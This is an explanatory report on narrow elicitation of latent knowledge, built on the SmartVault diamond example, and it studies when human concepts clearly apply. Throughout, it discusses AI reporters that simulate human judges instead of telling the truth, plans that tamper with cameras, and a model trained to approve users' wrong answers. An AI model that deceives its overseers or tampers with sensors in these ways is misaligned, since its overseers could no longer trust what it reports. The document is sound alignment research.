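# Deciding when human concepts clearly apply in narrow elicitation of latent knowledge

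## What narrow elicitation is and why it needs a boundary

Eliciting latent knowledge is a problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their developers intend. A trained model's latent knowledge consists of facts it has worked out about the world, and may use in its predictions, that never appear in anything its overseers see. The problem is to train the model to answer questions about these facts truthfully, even when nobody can check the answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, named the problem and introduced its standard example. The report addresses only a "narrow" version, limited to questions that already mean something to humans and have an unambiguous answer.

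That limit leaves out many hard questions. It also creates a new one, because somebody has to tell which questions fall inside it.

### The diamond vault

The standard example is a building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators (devices that act on the world, such as locks and motors). A human can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is a model called the predictor, which takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera will show if the system takes those actions. Humans judge whether the predicted footage looks good, another model learns to predict their judgments, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted footage would earn a high rating.

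Some of those action sequences keep the diamond in place. Others end with a fake on the pedestal or a camera showing a false image, but the footage looks the same. The humans cannot follow a complicated plan step by step, so they rate both kinds alike. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues were not satisfied with this, partly because a capable enough system might defeat the new sensors too, and partly because they thought it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from one's own AI.

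They propose attaching a reporter to the predictor. The reporter would use the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in natural language, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. If a thief hangs a screen in front of the camera, all later footage depends on the screen, so an accurate predictor must have computed something about it. If the reporter truthfully answered that the diamond was gone, the evaluators could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

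### Why correct labels are not enough

The obvious way to train a reporter is to have humans label examples. Developers could let a weak AI run the vault, so that humans can understand everything that happens from the video and the actions, and any tampering is crude enough for them to notice. The easy set consists of cases like these, which humans can label correctly and can tell that they can. Developers hope that a reporter trained on the easy set will also answer truthfully outside it.

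To find out how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagined a predictor that is a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows mark what depends on what and each variable has a probability distribution given the variables it depends on. The predictor fixes the variables for the actions and the footage so far, infers how likely the values of all the others are, and uses these to predict the footage to come. The human has a different Bayes net, whose variables are human concepts. They consider two reporters. The direct translator converts what the predictor has inferred into values for the human's variables and answers from those. The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, works out what a human would infer from seeing them, and gives that as its answer.

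The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares two worlds with identical footage to show the difference. The table below adds a third world, in which the theft happens in plain view. In each world, the question is whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the easy set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes, if humans can follow the plan |
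| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief hacks the camera and takes it | A diamond | No | Yes | No |

The easy set contains only cases where what a human would conclude from the footage is what happened. The two reporters therefore give the same answers on every case that humans label correctly, so they have the same loss, which is the error score that training reduces. Their answers differ only where the footage misleads, and humans can't label those cases correctly. Mistaken labels favor the human simulator, because it copies the mistake and the direct translator does not.

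Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a general result of this kind in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They consider training strategies that reward the answers an evaluator believes are right and that have no preference among agents that perform equally well in training. If the evaluator never errs during training but would err somewhere outside it, such a strategy may produce an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator would endorse. If the evaluator does err in training, in ways that an agent can learn to predict, then every fully capable agent is an evaluation simulator. In their example, an engineer correctly labels every code snippet used to train a model that checks code. The model may still learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say, and the two differ when bugs are too subtle for the engineer to notice.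 The theorem does not rule out methods that look inside the model or that have a built-in bias toward honest agents.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) also uses the distinction, to motivate an experiment with a small language model. The model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right, and its rewards partly favored agreeing with the user. Addition is convenient here because every sum has one right answer. After ordinary training, the model approved about 48 percent of the wrong answers. When the training prompts stated how suggestible the evaluator was, and the test prompt set that figure to zero, the rate fell to about 22 percent on average, although the habit persisted in three of the nine runs.

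### Ontology

This is less certain outside arithmetic. A model and a human may use different sets of concepts, or ontologies, to describe the world, and the direct translator then has to translate an answer from one to the other.

In Christiano and colleagues' example, the predictor has a variable for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever is at that position. The human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". Neither ontology is mistaken. To translate, the reporter searches the positions for the diamond and checks which of the human's values covers the position where it finds it. The human's variable is a function of the predictor's variables, and in this case the function is simple.

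Other functions could be far more complicated. A predictor might represent a room as atoms, or forecast events from sociological principles that don't refer to any individual's beliefs. The authors worried most about mismatches too messy to describe as a difference in level of detail. They admitted that they had no precise way to specify the translating functions in general, or to say why such functions should exist. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, named this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

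Even with a better translator, some questions may have no settled answer. If the diamond is halfway through the vault door, the predictor may have every coordinate right, but it may still be unsettled whether the diamond is "inside the vault", because the human concept does not cover doorways. Friedl and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the developers and the agent share the same variables and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. They grant that without this assumption it becomes unclear what an honest answer would be. A boundary for narrow elicitation has to pick out the situations in which something like that assumption holds.

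### Narrow and ambitious elicitation

Christiano and colleagues define narrow elicitation by two conditions. The question must already make sense to the human who asks it, and a person who knew what was really going on would have to see a single right answer. The answer need not be apparent to the person watching the camera. A theft behind a hacked camera therefore falls within the definition as a clear case, since anyone who knew what had happened would agree that the diamond was gone. A case is borderline if the full facts would still leave the question unsettled, as with the diamond in the doorway.

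The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the goal as getting honest answers to "straightforward" questions, where the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it. This narrow goal does not require the system to teach humans new concepts. Important events may even happen that humans have no way to ask about, and the system may attribute them to chance.

Ambitious elicitation would also give good answers where concepts are strained, new or disputed. Christiano and colleagues use "ambitious" for a system that could report, for instance, whether something a person would not approve of had influenced that person's decision. In their example, someone watches a ten-second advertisement, chosen with great skill by a marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips. Five years later, the person decides to devote their time to making paperclips, and they find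 nothing wrong with their reasoning when they look back over it. Christiano and colleagues think the kinds of methods they explored probably could not flag this influence. They also put the question "How good are the consequences of this action?" well outside the narrow problem.

They gave two reasons for starting with the narrow problem. It is a sensible first step even for someone who wants to solve the ambitious problem later, and it may be enough for safety, because an AI that keeps people safe gives them time to grow wiser and settle the hard questions themselves. In a future that is going well, it should also be clear whether people are alive and healthy, so if this is a borderline question, something has already gone wrong.

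### Three jobs for a boundary

How precisely we need to define "unambiguous" depends on what we use the definition for. We may need it to decide whether a supposed failure counts against a method, which questions to use in training, or when overseers may rely on a deployed system's answer. The division into these three uses is this report's own, not Christiano and colleagues', though much of what they wrote is relevant to one or another of them.

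They had the first job chiefly in mind. Their research takes the form of a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible world where the method produces a bad reporter. To win, the breaker must show that the trained model gives a bad answer despite knowing better, and that requires three things:

- The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how humans would answer more or less any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
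- Its answer is unambiguously wrong. Usually this means that the question concerns something concrete that a human can easily grasp, and that the situation is a central example of its kind. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs is a central example of robbery. A scheme that replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time with new carbon over many years is not.
- The model knows that its answer is wrong. The best sign is a model that correctly predicts the observable effects of an event while denying that the event took place.

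Christiano and colleagues give no formal test and no definition of "knowledge". They leave the verdict to human judgment, which is enough here because the breaker chooses the case and needs only one. If an example looks doubtful, the breaker can switch to a plainer one, and a human simulator provides plenty, since it misses even the simplest theft if it is well hidden. A boundary that wrongly excluded most real failures would still work if it kept a few of the obvious ones. The Alignment Research Center's early 2022 contest gives this some support. It drew 197 proposals, and the organizers could answer the main families, which covered about 90 percent of them, with counterexamples. They reported many fuzzy judgment calls about who deserved a prize, but the counterexamples mostly depended on whether training could still produce something like a human simulator. The boundary's imprecision would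 start to matter only once a method had no plain failures left, and Christiano and colleagues would count reaching that point as significant progress.

In their scheme, the human should ask only training questions that he or she thinks have an unambiguous answer. They suggest scoring each answer A against a generated alternative A′. A gets a loss of 1 if a human finds it unambiguously worse than A′, and a loss of 0 otherwise. When neither answer is clearly worse, as on a borderline question, the reporter is not penalized for giving either one.

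The caution is needed because of the human simulator. Suppose a borderline question is included by mistake under stricter scoring, and the human labels it "yes" out of habit. The habit is a fact about the human, not about the diamond, so a reporter that models humans will match the label more often than one that translates from the predictor. Each such arbitrary label pushes training a little toward the human simulator. A few may do no harm if the method otherwise favors honesty. The authors roughly estimate that a method that needs 10,000 examples could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000.

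So when picking training data, it is safer to leave out a good question than to let in a bad one. But leaving questions out makes the training and test sets less like the conditions of use. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that train on easy tasks in the hope of good answers on hard ones, and methods that use no labels. The test datasets for these methods often contain only items to which the model can give a well-defined answer. When Canavan and colleagues built datasets that also included other items, no technique performed reliably well, and combining techniques helped only in part. A good score on a dataset restricted to well-defined questions is therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform in use, where some questions will not be well defined.

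In deployment, no one chooses which case comes up. The search procedure produces a plan, the reporter's answer is that the diamond will be safe, and the overseers must decide whether to act on that answer. They need to know whether the case is clear, but that depends on facts they don't have. Footage of a diamond on a pedestal fits an untouched diamond and a good fake equally well. It also fits intermediate cases in which "the same diamond" has no settled meaning.

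The boundary needs to be precise because mistakes in either direction are harmful. If overseers mistake a borderline case for a clear one, they will treat "the diamond is safe" as an assurance when it no longer is one. If they mistake a clear case for a borderline one, they may dismiss a plain theft as a quibble over definitions. A breaker who misjudges an example can withdraw it, but overseers may have already carried out a plan by the time they find they misjudged it. They also can't count on such mistakes being rare, because the search procedure favors plans that get good answers, and a gap in the boundary is one way for a plan to get them.

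For a system already in use, Christiano and colleagues would train many different reporters and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. This gives some protection against a reporter that simulates humans, but it helps less on borderline questions, where even honest reporters could disagree. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes the Alignment Research Center's next line of work, which tries to rely less on translation. It would look within the predictor's workings for the explanation of why a diamond normally appears on camera, then check whether the same explanation holds for each new plan. Normally the image is steady because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames of video, the image is just as steady for a different reason, and overseers could reject the plan on that basis alone. At the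 time, the center had no adequate account of what an "explanation" is. The method would also still need a boundary between the normal reason and all others, and a starting set of cases in which the diamond really did stay in the vault.

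## Hidden facts and unsettled questions

Overseers may be unable to say whether the diamond is safe because they are missing a fact, or because no fact settles the question. Better information helps if someone has hacked the camera, but not if the diamond is stuck in the doorway, so judging any case starts with deciding which problem the overseers face.

### Kumar's two problems

Ramana Kumar, an AI safety researcher, drew this distinction in December 2021, in the comments under the Alignment Research Center's announcement of its report. In his first problem, which the hacked camera illustrates, a human rater can't distinguish a good state of the world from a bad one that looks good. A system that picks actions to earn good labels may end up picking ones that lead to bad states, because controlling what the sensors show is easier than controlling everything else. His second problem arises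 in worlds so strange that the state itself does not resolve the question, and humans would need more judgment and deliberation to work out what the answer should be.

The report's three authors all replied. Ajeya Cotra said they were setting the second problem aside, with one caveat. A thief might use technology so advanced that no human could follow an explanation of it, at least within the computing budget for training. Humans would then be unable to understand much about the state of the world. Cotra still counted this as an instance of the first problem, because humans would understand the outcome, that the diamond is no longer in the room. The report makes the same allowance, and most of the failures it describes involve events that a human might not be able to follow.

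Mark Xu suspected that Kumar's two problems might be a single phenomenon. He called a question narrow if the state of the world always resolves it. He thought questions about whether a diamond is present met this condition, and suggested treating that as an empirical claim about diamonds. A fake diamond, or tiny robots that filter what a human sees, could make the real diamond's absence impossible to detect, but it would still definitely be absent. The AI should therefore answer correctly however alien the world becomes. The right answer is roughly the one humans would give if the sensors were working as intended, and reaching it doesn't require long reflection. Xu cared about this because the world might become strange much faster than humans could understand it. Reliable answers to plain questions could give them a small, comprehensible environment in which to think.

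Christiano agreed that the distinction was real and that the report was about the first problem. But he thought ambiguity belonged to particular properties of the world in a given state, and he did not want to sort whole states into those that a human understands and those that a human doesn't. He imagined a world with two rooms, one normal and easy to answer questions about, the other crazy and hard to answer questions about. Both rooms belong to the same state. He added that in reality the ordinary and the strange are much more mixed up than this.

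He also doubted that anyone could say what it means to understand a state. One possible test is whether a human can predict what will happen next, but it is unclear how good their forecasts would need to be, since the predictor's are almost always far better, even for typical actions. When Christiano imagined translating from one model of reality to another, most weird states still had a translation. The translation lost detail that mattered for prediction, and a human would experience that detail as noise, perhaps very surprising noise. Cotra's thief fits this description because the translation leaves out the technology but still shows that the diamond is gone.

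Xu's condition is stricter than Christiano's. Xu requires every state to resolve the question, and "Is the diamond in the vault?" fails that test if a diamond can get stuck in a doorway. Christiano asks only whether the state at hand resolves it, so his version is the one to use for classifying single cases. One could defend Xu by reading his "empirical claim" to mean that in-between states are possible but hardly ever occur. That is plausible for a vault that nobody is interfering with, but less so when a system is searching through plans. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, worried that optimization would find the cases where the details of a human concept matter.

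### States, readings and answers

Let *S* be the set of possible states of the world, where a state includes everything that has happened up to the moment of the question. An observation map *o* gives the sensor reading that overseers would get in each state. A question is a partial function *q* from states to "yes" or "no". It gives an answer only for some states, which make up its domain.

- A state *s* is a clear case for *q* if *s* is in the domain of *q*, and a borderline case if it is not.
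- A clear case *s* is a hidden-fact case if some other clear case *t* has the same reading, *o*(*t*) = *o*(*s*), but a different answer, *q*(*t*) ≠ *q*(*s*).

Here are five states for the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

| State | What happened | Reading | Answer | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody touched the diamond | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Clear, hidden fact |
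| 2 | A thief took it and fed the camera a false image | Diamond on the pedestal | No | Clear, hidden fact |
| 3 | A thief carried it out in plain view | Thief leaving with the diamond | No | Clear, nothing hidden |
| 4 | It got stuck halfway through the door, in plain view | Diamond in the doorway | None | Borderline |
| 5 | It got stuck halfway through the door, behind a false image | Diamond on the pedestal | None | Borderline |

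State 1 counts as a hidden-fact case even though nothing has gone wrong, because overseers who see the diamond on its pedestal and correctly conclude that it is safe would have concluded the same in state 2. In state 4, the overseers see everything and still have no answer. State 5 combines both problems, so overseers who discover that the image is false still have no answer, as in state 4.

The kind of case depends on the question as well as the state, as Christiano's two rooms suggest. The answer to "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" is "no" in states 4 and 5, so both states are clear cases for that question.

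Hidden facts and unsettled questions need different remedies. Suppose the overseers add a second camera that nobody has tampered with. States 1, 2 and 5 now produce three different readings, and the table has no hidden-fact cases left. In general, adding sensors can remove hidden-fact cases but never create them, because two states that look alike with the extra sensors must already have looked alike without them. If every state had its own reading, there would be no hidden-fact cases. States 4 and 5 would still be borderline, because adding sensors does not change *q*.

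The overseers could instead rule that the diamond is in the vault if more than half of it is inside the door. This might give states 4 and 5 an answer, but it would not reveal anything the camera had missed. It could even create hidden facts. If the camera can't distinguish a diamond that is 51 percent inside from one that is 49 percent inside, the rule turns two borderline states with the same reading into two clear ones with opposite answers.

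Sensors can fail to show whether a question is settled, as well as how it is settled, but the definition of a hidden fact covers only the second. In a sixth state, the thief has taken the diamond and wedged a replica in the doorway. The answer is "no", and the reading is the same as in state 4, which has no answer. Because no other state has that reading, the definition does not count this as a hidden-fact case, even though overseers looking at the doorway can't tell whether the answer is "no" or there isn't one.

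The commenter Scott Viteri had described the setting with similar functions. One maps each state of the world to a camera image, and another maps each state to "true" or "false" according to how a human would evaluate it. A human who sees only the image has to infer the state. Many states fit the image, so the human picks the one that seemed most likely beforehand and evaluates that state. A human simulator answers the same way. If state 1 seems the most likely explanation of a diamond on the pedestal, the simulator answers "yes" in states 1, 2 and 5.

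Viteri's evaluation function assigns a verdict to every state, so in his model a direct translator always has a verdict to report. With a partial function that is undefined in state 5, the translator has no verdict to report there. If the reporter may answer only "yes" or "no", it has to choose its answer in that state using a rule that is not part of the human concept.

The same gap matters when the predictor assigns probability to more than one state. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.7 to state 2, 0.1 to state 1 and 0.2 to state 5. The reporter may truthfully put the probability of "no" at 0.7. Overseers would be wrong to take the other 0.3 as the chance that the diamond is still in the vault. That chance is only 0.1, and the remaining 0.2 is the chance that the question has no settled answer. An honest reporter would have to give that 0.2 separately.

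### Whether the two kinds of ambiguity are the same

Xu had replied that there was no ambiguity about whether a state contained a diamond, only about whether a human could detect it from any set of observations. Kumar disagreed because he thought the two types of ambiguity were "one and the same". He allowed that this might depend on what counts as an observation, since people are limited to observations they can carry out. In another exchange in the same thread, he explained an intuition that supports the objection: beliefs about which world we are in have to lead us to anticipate particular experiences.

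In terms of the model, suppose an observation map records everything anyone could ever find out. If two states have the same reading on this map, then on Kumar's view *q* can't be "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The supposed difference between them would not affect anyone's experience, so the human concept could not depend on it. The objection applies only to facts that no observation could uncover. It doesn't apply to ordinary hidden facts, such as the difference between state 1 and state 2, which a visit to the vault would reveal.

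Christiano replied that such facts are easy to construct, although he had no precise definition of "no ambiguity". In a toy universe simple enough for us to understand exactly which features give rise to human beliefs about diamonds, we could check any situation for those features. In some situations the answer would be plain to us, but the people living there could not discover it through any sequence of actions.

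The report by Christiano and colleagues describes a universe, borrowed from the Game of Life, that can serve as a test. It is a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if it has two or three live neighbors, a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three, and all other cells are dead at the next step. The humans in this universe can't see individual cells, only how many are alive in each region of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. They infer the presence of objects from changes in these counts. For instance, a "D" has a size of five and moves diagonally, and an "A" has a size of four and stays still. Each familiar object corresponds to a precise pattern of cells. The direct translator answers questions about whether an object is at some location by checking for its pattern there.

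Suppose one region contains a single A and nothing else, and nothing ever runs into it. In a second history, the A sits ten cells to the left, still well inside the region. The count is four at every step in both histories, so inhabitants who cannot send anything toward the A cannot find out where in the region it is. Yet the question "Is there an A at this location?" has a different answer in each history. The A is an ordinary, clear-cut example in both, and the inhabitants already use the concept of location.

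This example shows that hidden facts differ from unsettled questions, even when nobody can uncover the fact. Part of Kumar's intuition still holds. If a moving object had hit the A, the collision would have happened in a different place in each history and could have changed the later counts. Perhaps the inhabitants could have a concept of location only if differences in location sometimes affected what they observe, but it doesn't follow that those differences must do so every time.

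The toy universe offers less help with real diamonds, because its questions have exact answers only by stipulation. The natural pattern for an A is a two-by-two block of live cells. A ring of four live cells around a dead one also never changes, because each live cell has two live neighbors and survives, while the dead cell has four and stays dead. The count is again four at every step. If an A has to be a two-by-two block, the ring is not an A. But the inhabitants have only ever known an A as something that counts as four and doesn't move, so they might reasonably call the ring an A too. The answer depends on what the person who listed the patterns wrote down, not on how the inhabitants use the word, and nobody has written such a list for diamonds.

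The center (ARC) later returned to the same universe in *Finding gliders in the game of life*, which is about locating gliders, small patterns that travel diagonally, by searching for the "reason" behind correlations in a model's output. ARC chose the example because it is much simpler than real physics, and expected the method to apply just as well to finding a strawberry within a model of quantum field theory. A glider is an easier target in one respect, because its pattern is exact, while ARC acknowledged in the 2021 report that it is not at all clear which patterns of atoms count as a strawberry.

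A fact that is hidden from humans may also be hidden from the predictor. The predictor in the toy universe starts with a probability for each possible history of the cells and discards those that don't fit the observed counts. Both possible locations of the A fit the counts. The predictor can give one a higher probability only if something else makes it more likely, such as where the collision that created the A took place. Otherwise the question has a definite answer but there is no latent knowledge to elicit, and a truthful reporter can only give the probability of each location.

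Elsewhere in the thread, one participant imagined a more extreme case, in which the camera and actuators are connected to a box that simulates the world as a human pictures it and feeds the results to the camera. Another objected that a predictor of this kind would work just like one that took the tampered and safe states to be the same, so its model of the world would hold no latent knowledge of the difference. The reply was that the predictor knows about the tampering because it caused the tampering and had to reason about how it worked to predict what would follow. If so, the evidence lies in how the world reached its present state, which is why a state in the model above includes its history.

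The two sides agreed that tampering that never leaves any sign is unrealistic. For example, somebody might remove the box, and the camera would then show that the diamond was missing. Facts that nobody could uncover are useful for separating the two concepts, but most of the hidden facts that overseers face will leave traces.

### Five test cases

The five cases below, made up for this report, are tests for the proposals in later sections. Cases A and D adapt examples from Christiano and colleagues. The question in each case is "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

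| Case | What happened | What the overseers see |
|---|---|---|
| A | A thief swapped the diamond for a fake, using a known trick | A diamond on the pedestal |
| B | Technology that no human understands removed the diamond and put a false image on the camera | A diamond on the pedestal |
| C | A machine ground the diamond to dust, left all the dust in the vault and put a false image on the camera | A diamond on the pedestal |
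| D | Over many years, a machine replaced the diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon | A diamond on the pedestal |
| E | A machine sealed the intact diamond in an opaque case that will destroy it if anyone inspects the contents | A closed case |

Cases A and B have the same outcome, and anyone who knew the full facts would answer "no" in both. They differ in whether a human could understand how the diamond left. Under Cotra's caveat, this difference shouldn't matter, so a good test should give both cases the same verdict.

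In C, the overseers could know where every grain of dust is and still disagree about whether "the diamond" means the stone or the material it was made of, which no sensor can measure. The dust is still diamond in the chemist's sense, and none of it has left the vault, but the owner of a gem would probably say that the diamond no longer exists.

In D, there is a diamond on the pedestal throughout, so "Is there a diamond in the vault?" always has a clear answer. It is much less clear whether this is still the diamond that the owner put there. This second question is also hard to fit into the model, which assumes that every state is either inside the domain of *q* or outside it. After the machine has replaced one atom, the answer is still plainly "yes". If the answer is no longer plain after the last atom, it should have stopped being plain at some particular replacement, but nobody could say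 which one.

E has a twin in which the case was empty when the machine sealed it. The overseers see the same closed case in both, but the answer is "yes" in E and "no" in its twin, so both are hidden-fact cases. Unlike the inhabitants of the toy universe, the overseers can try to find out by opening the case. They may learn that the diamond was there, but by then it no longer is, so they can never confirm a "yes" while it is still true. E is borderline if a question is settled only when someone could confirm the answer, but as clear as A if it is enough that the diamond is in fact inside.

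## Testing a case by familiarity

One way to separate clear cases from borderline ones is to ask how closely a situation resembles those in which people learned and used the concept. People learned "in the vault" from objects that were wholly inside or wholly outside, and the phrase applies clearly to such objects. It may not apply clearly to a diamond that a machine has ground to dust. Under this proposal, overseers would rely on a question only in situations similar to those people know.

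The proposal is attractive because overseers might be able to apply it without knowing the answer to the question. It is also cautious, since it does not extend concepts to unfamiliar situations. *Concept extrapolation key posts*, a collection on the forum LessWrong, describes the bolder aim of safely extending a concept from the narrow training situation in which it was defined to more general ones. Some of these may be so extreme that the original concept makes little sense, as when someone tries to define "human beings" in terms of quantum fields. The argument for extending concepts anyway is that training data never covers enough situations. Without extrapolation, a familiarity test works only if the familiar situations include every case that overseers need an answer about and exclude the cases that have no answer.

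### What has to be familiar

The sensor input, the process that produced the outcome and the concept can each be familiar or unfamiliar. In case B, unknown technology removes the diamond and a false image hides the removal. The footage and the concept of a missing diamond are familiar, but the process is not.

To measure whether an input is familiar, developers can compare it with the training data. If *x* is a vector that represents the input, and the training inputs have mean *μ* and covariance matrix *Σ*, its Mahalanobis distance is

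√((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)).

The distance is large when *x* differs from the average in ways that training inputs rarely do. For text, a common measure is perplexity, which is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *P*(*u*ᵢ | *u*₁, …, *u*ᵢ₋₁)),

where *N* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and *P* is the probability the model gave each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Both measures need a cutoff. Developers could set one that 99 percent of the easy set falls below, but the easy set can't show how many harder cases, equally clear, would land above it.

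Resemblance between causes is harder to measure, because every event is new in some detail. Developers would have to compare the predictor's account of this outcome with its account of ordinary ones, as mechanistic anomaly detection tries to do, and then decide which differences count. Two examples from Christiano and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar process matters when it replaces something people thought they could explain. In the first, Bob picks a random number between 1 and 10 and says "7" because tiny machines in his brain have nudged a neuron. The researchers would accept "randomness" as the explanation, since people have no more detailed account of why someone picks 7. In the second, Bob says that the capital of France is Paris. If a machine has replaced the relevant part of his brain and computed the answer, it would be plainly wrong to say that he answered from what he learned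 at school. The threshold therefore depends on how detailed people's explanations are, and can't be captured by a single number.

The minimum requirement for a concept is that people have it. A reader asked Christiano how elicitation should work for AlphaZero, a system that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, when its concepts are foreign to the user. He replied that if a person knows nothing about Go, the system may have no latent knowledge that means anything to them, and he would not then require elicitation to do anything. He wanted experiments to focus on people who understand enough to ask hard questions but play much worse than the system, and he suggested fairly weak amateurs. Such a player may know what it means to capture a group of stones but not know whether a particular group can escape. Christiano also wanted the developers to have access to human explanations, answers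 or discussions of the terms, because he saw no other way to establish what they mean.

A concept can pass this test and still give no definite answers. For a long time people blamed disease on miasma, or bad air. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, an AI explains flu by viruses while its overseers explain it by miasma. Christiano and colleagues would not accept a wrong answer about miasma as a convincing failure, because the human theory is too thin for statements about miasma to be unambiguous. They do have a rough idea of what the AI should answer. If ten people fall ill after a party, and miasma is the only way the overseers explain such clusters, the AI should report that miasma was present. If somebody poisoned all ten guests, it should not, because the poisoner only happened to produce the same pattern. But they expect the boundary between such cases to be less clear than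 in a case about diamonds.

A stricter test would compare outcomes. Developers could collect past situations in which people described something as in or out of a building, find those whose outcomes most resemble the present one, and check whether people's use of the words gave a clear answer in those cases. They would need to decide how similar a precedent has to be, and in which respects. For example, an object's position relative to the door matters to whether it is "in the vault" and the color of its pedestal does not, but a general measure of similarity would not show this.

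### Applying the tests to the five cases

The table applies three tests to cases A to E, where the question is always whether the diamond is still in the vault. The tests compare the footage with earlier recordings of a diamond on its pedestal, and the process with the kinds of events that people know about and understand.

| Case | Footage | Process | Precedents for the outcome | Status of the question |
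|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: swapped for a fake by a known trick | Familiar | Familiar | Many, all pointing to "no" | Clear |
| B: removed by technology nobody understands | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Many, all pointing to "no" | Clear |
| C: ground to dust that stays in the vault | Familiar | Familiar | Some for each answer | Borderline |
| D: replaced atom by atom over many years | Familiar | Unfamiliar | None that settles it | Borderline by the end |
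| E: sealed in a case that destroys it on inspection | Unfamiliar | Familiar | Many, all pointing to "yes" | Clear |

A test based on footage gets three of the five wrong. It counts C and D as clear because the false image or the replacement atoms look just like the original diamond, and it counts E as unclear only because the camera does not usually show a closed case. It correctly counts A and B as clear, but overseers who then trusted the footage would give the wrong answer in both.

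A test based on the process gets B and C wrong. It rejects B because no human could follow how the diamond left, and it accepts C because people understand what grinding does.

The mistake about B would be serious, because the SmartVault's AI exists to carry out plans that humans can't follow. Overseers could prevent the theft in B by rejecting every plan that works in an unfamiliar way, but they would also reject unfamiliar plans that keep the diamond safe, and would lose much of the reason for having the system.

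Mistakes like the one about C can happen without exotic machinery. Christiano and colleagues describe an ordinary room in which someone replaces a chair one tiny piece at a time between 7:05 and 7:06. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether to call the result the same chair, even though anyone can understand the question "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" They also consider an AI that represents the world as constantly changing physical fields and has no concept of a lasting object. If nobody has touched the chair, this AI should still answer that it is the same one. The concept has to be familiar to the people asking, but the predictor need not use it to represent the world.

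Looking for precedents gives the right verdict in all five cases, though five invented examples can't show that it works in general. It also requires someone to know the outcome. Overseers who see a diamond on a pedestal will look up precedents for a diamond on a pedestal, and they will find plenty whether the real case is A, B, C or D. For those four cases, they will get the same results as they would from the footage test. To do better, they need a description of what actually happened, and a human simulator would only give them the description they would have written themselves.

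### Whether answers carry over to unfamiliar cases

Overseers could still use familiarity to decide when to trust a reporter, if reporters do well on familiar cases and badly on others. Researchers have studied this with probes, which are rudimentary reporters. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a language model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) and predicts whether a statement is true.

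In an early test, reported in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob". For example, when asked whether a city lay in the Northern Hemisphere, Bob answered "yes" if the city's longitude was greater than zero, which confuses north with east. The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. To pass, a probe had to track the correct answer even when the model was about to output a different one.

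They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behavior each probe recovered:

(probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor came from probes trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling came from probes trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap between them. When the researchers trained it on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it recovered 75 percent of the gap. Its average AUROC in that test was 0.79, compared with 0.53 for the floor and 0.87 for the ceiling.

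For some datasets, "easy" meant something close to "familiar". The researchers ranked the hemisphere questions by the city's population, so the probes were trained on big cities and tested on small ones. The best method overall recovered 92 percent of the gap there, but only 40 percent on a set of science questions. Probes can therefore generalize from well-known things to obscure ones, but how well depends on the subject.

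Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector. They took the probe outputs from every layer of the model for Alice's easy questions and measured the Mahalanobis distance of new examples from that collection. They trained the detector without any examples of Bob, yet it distinguished his hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. The prompts were much alike apart from the name, so the detector picked up a change in how the model reached its answers. This supports the idea that an unfamiliar process can be a useful warning sign.

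An AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks examples, so the researchers did not have to pick a cutoff. They noted that anyone using the detector would have to pick one by weighing false alarms against missed cases. They expected this to be difficult when the detector has seen only easy truthful answers and must also accept hard truthful ones as normal. Every question in the experiment had a correct answer, so the results can't show what a probe or a detector would do with a borderline case.

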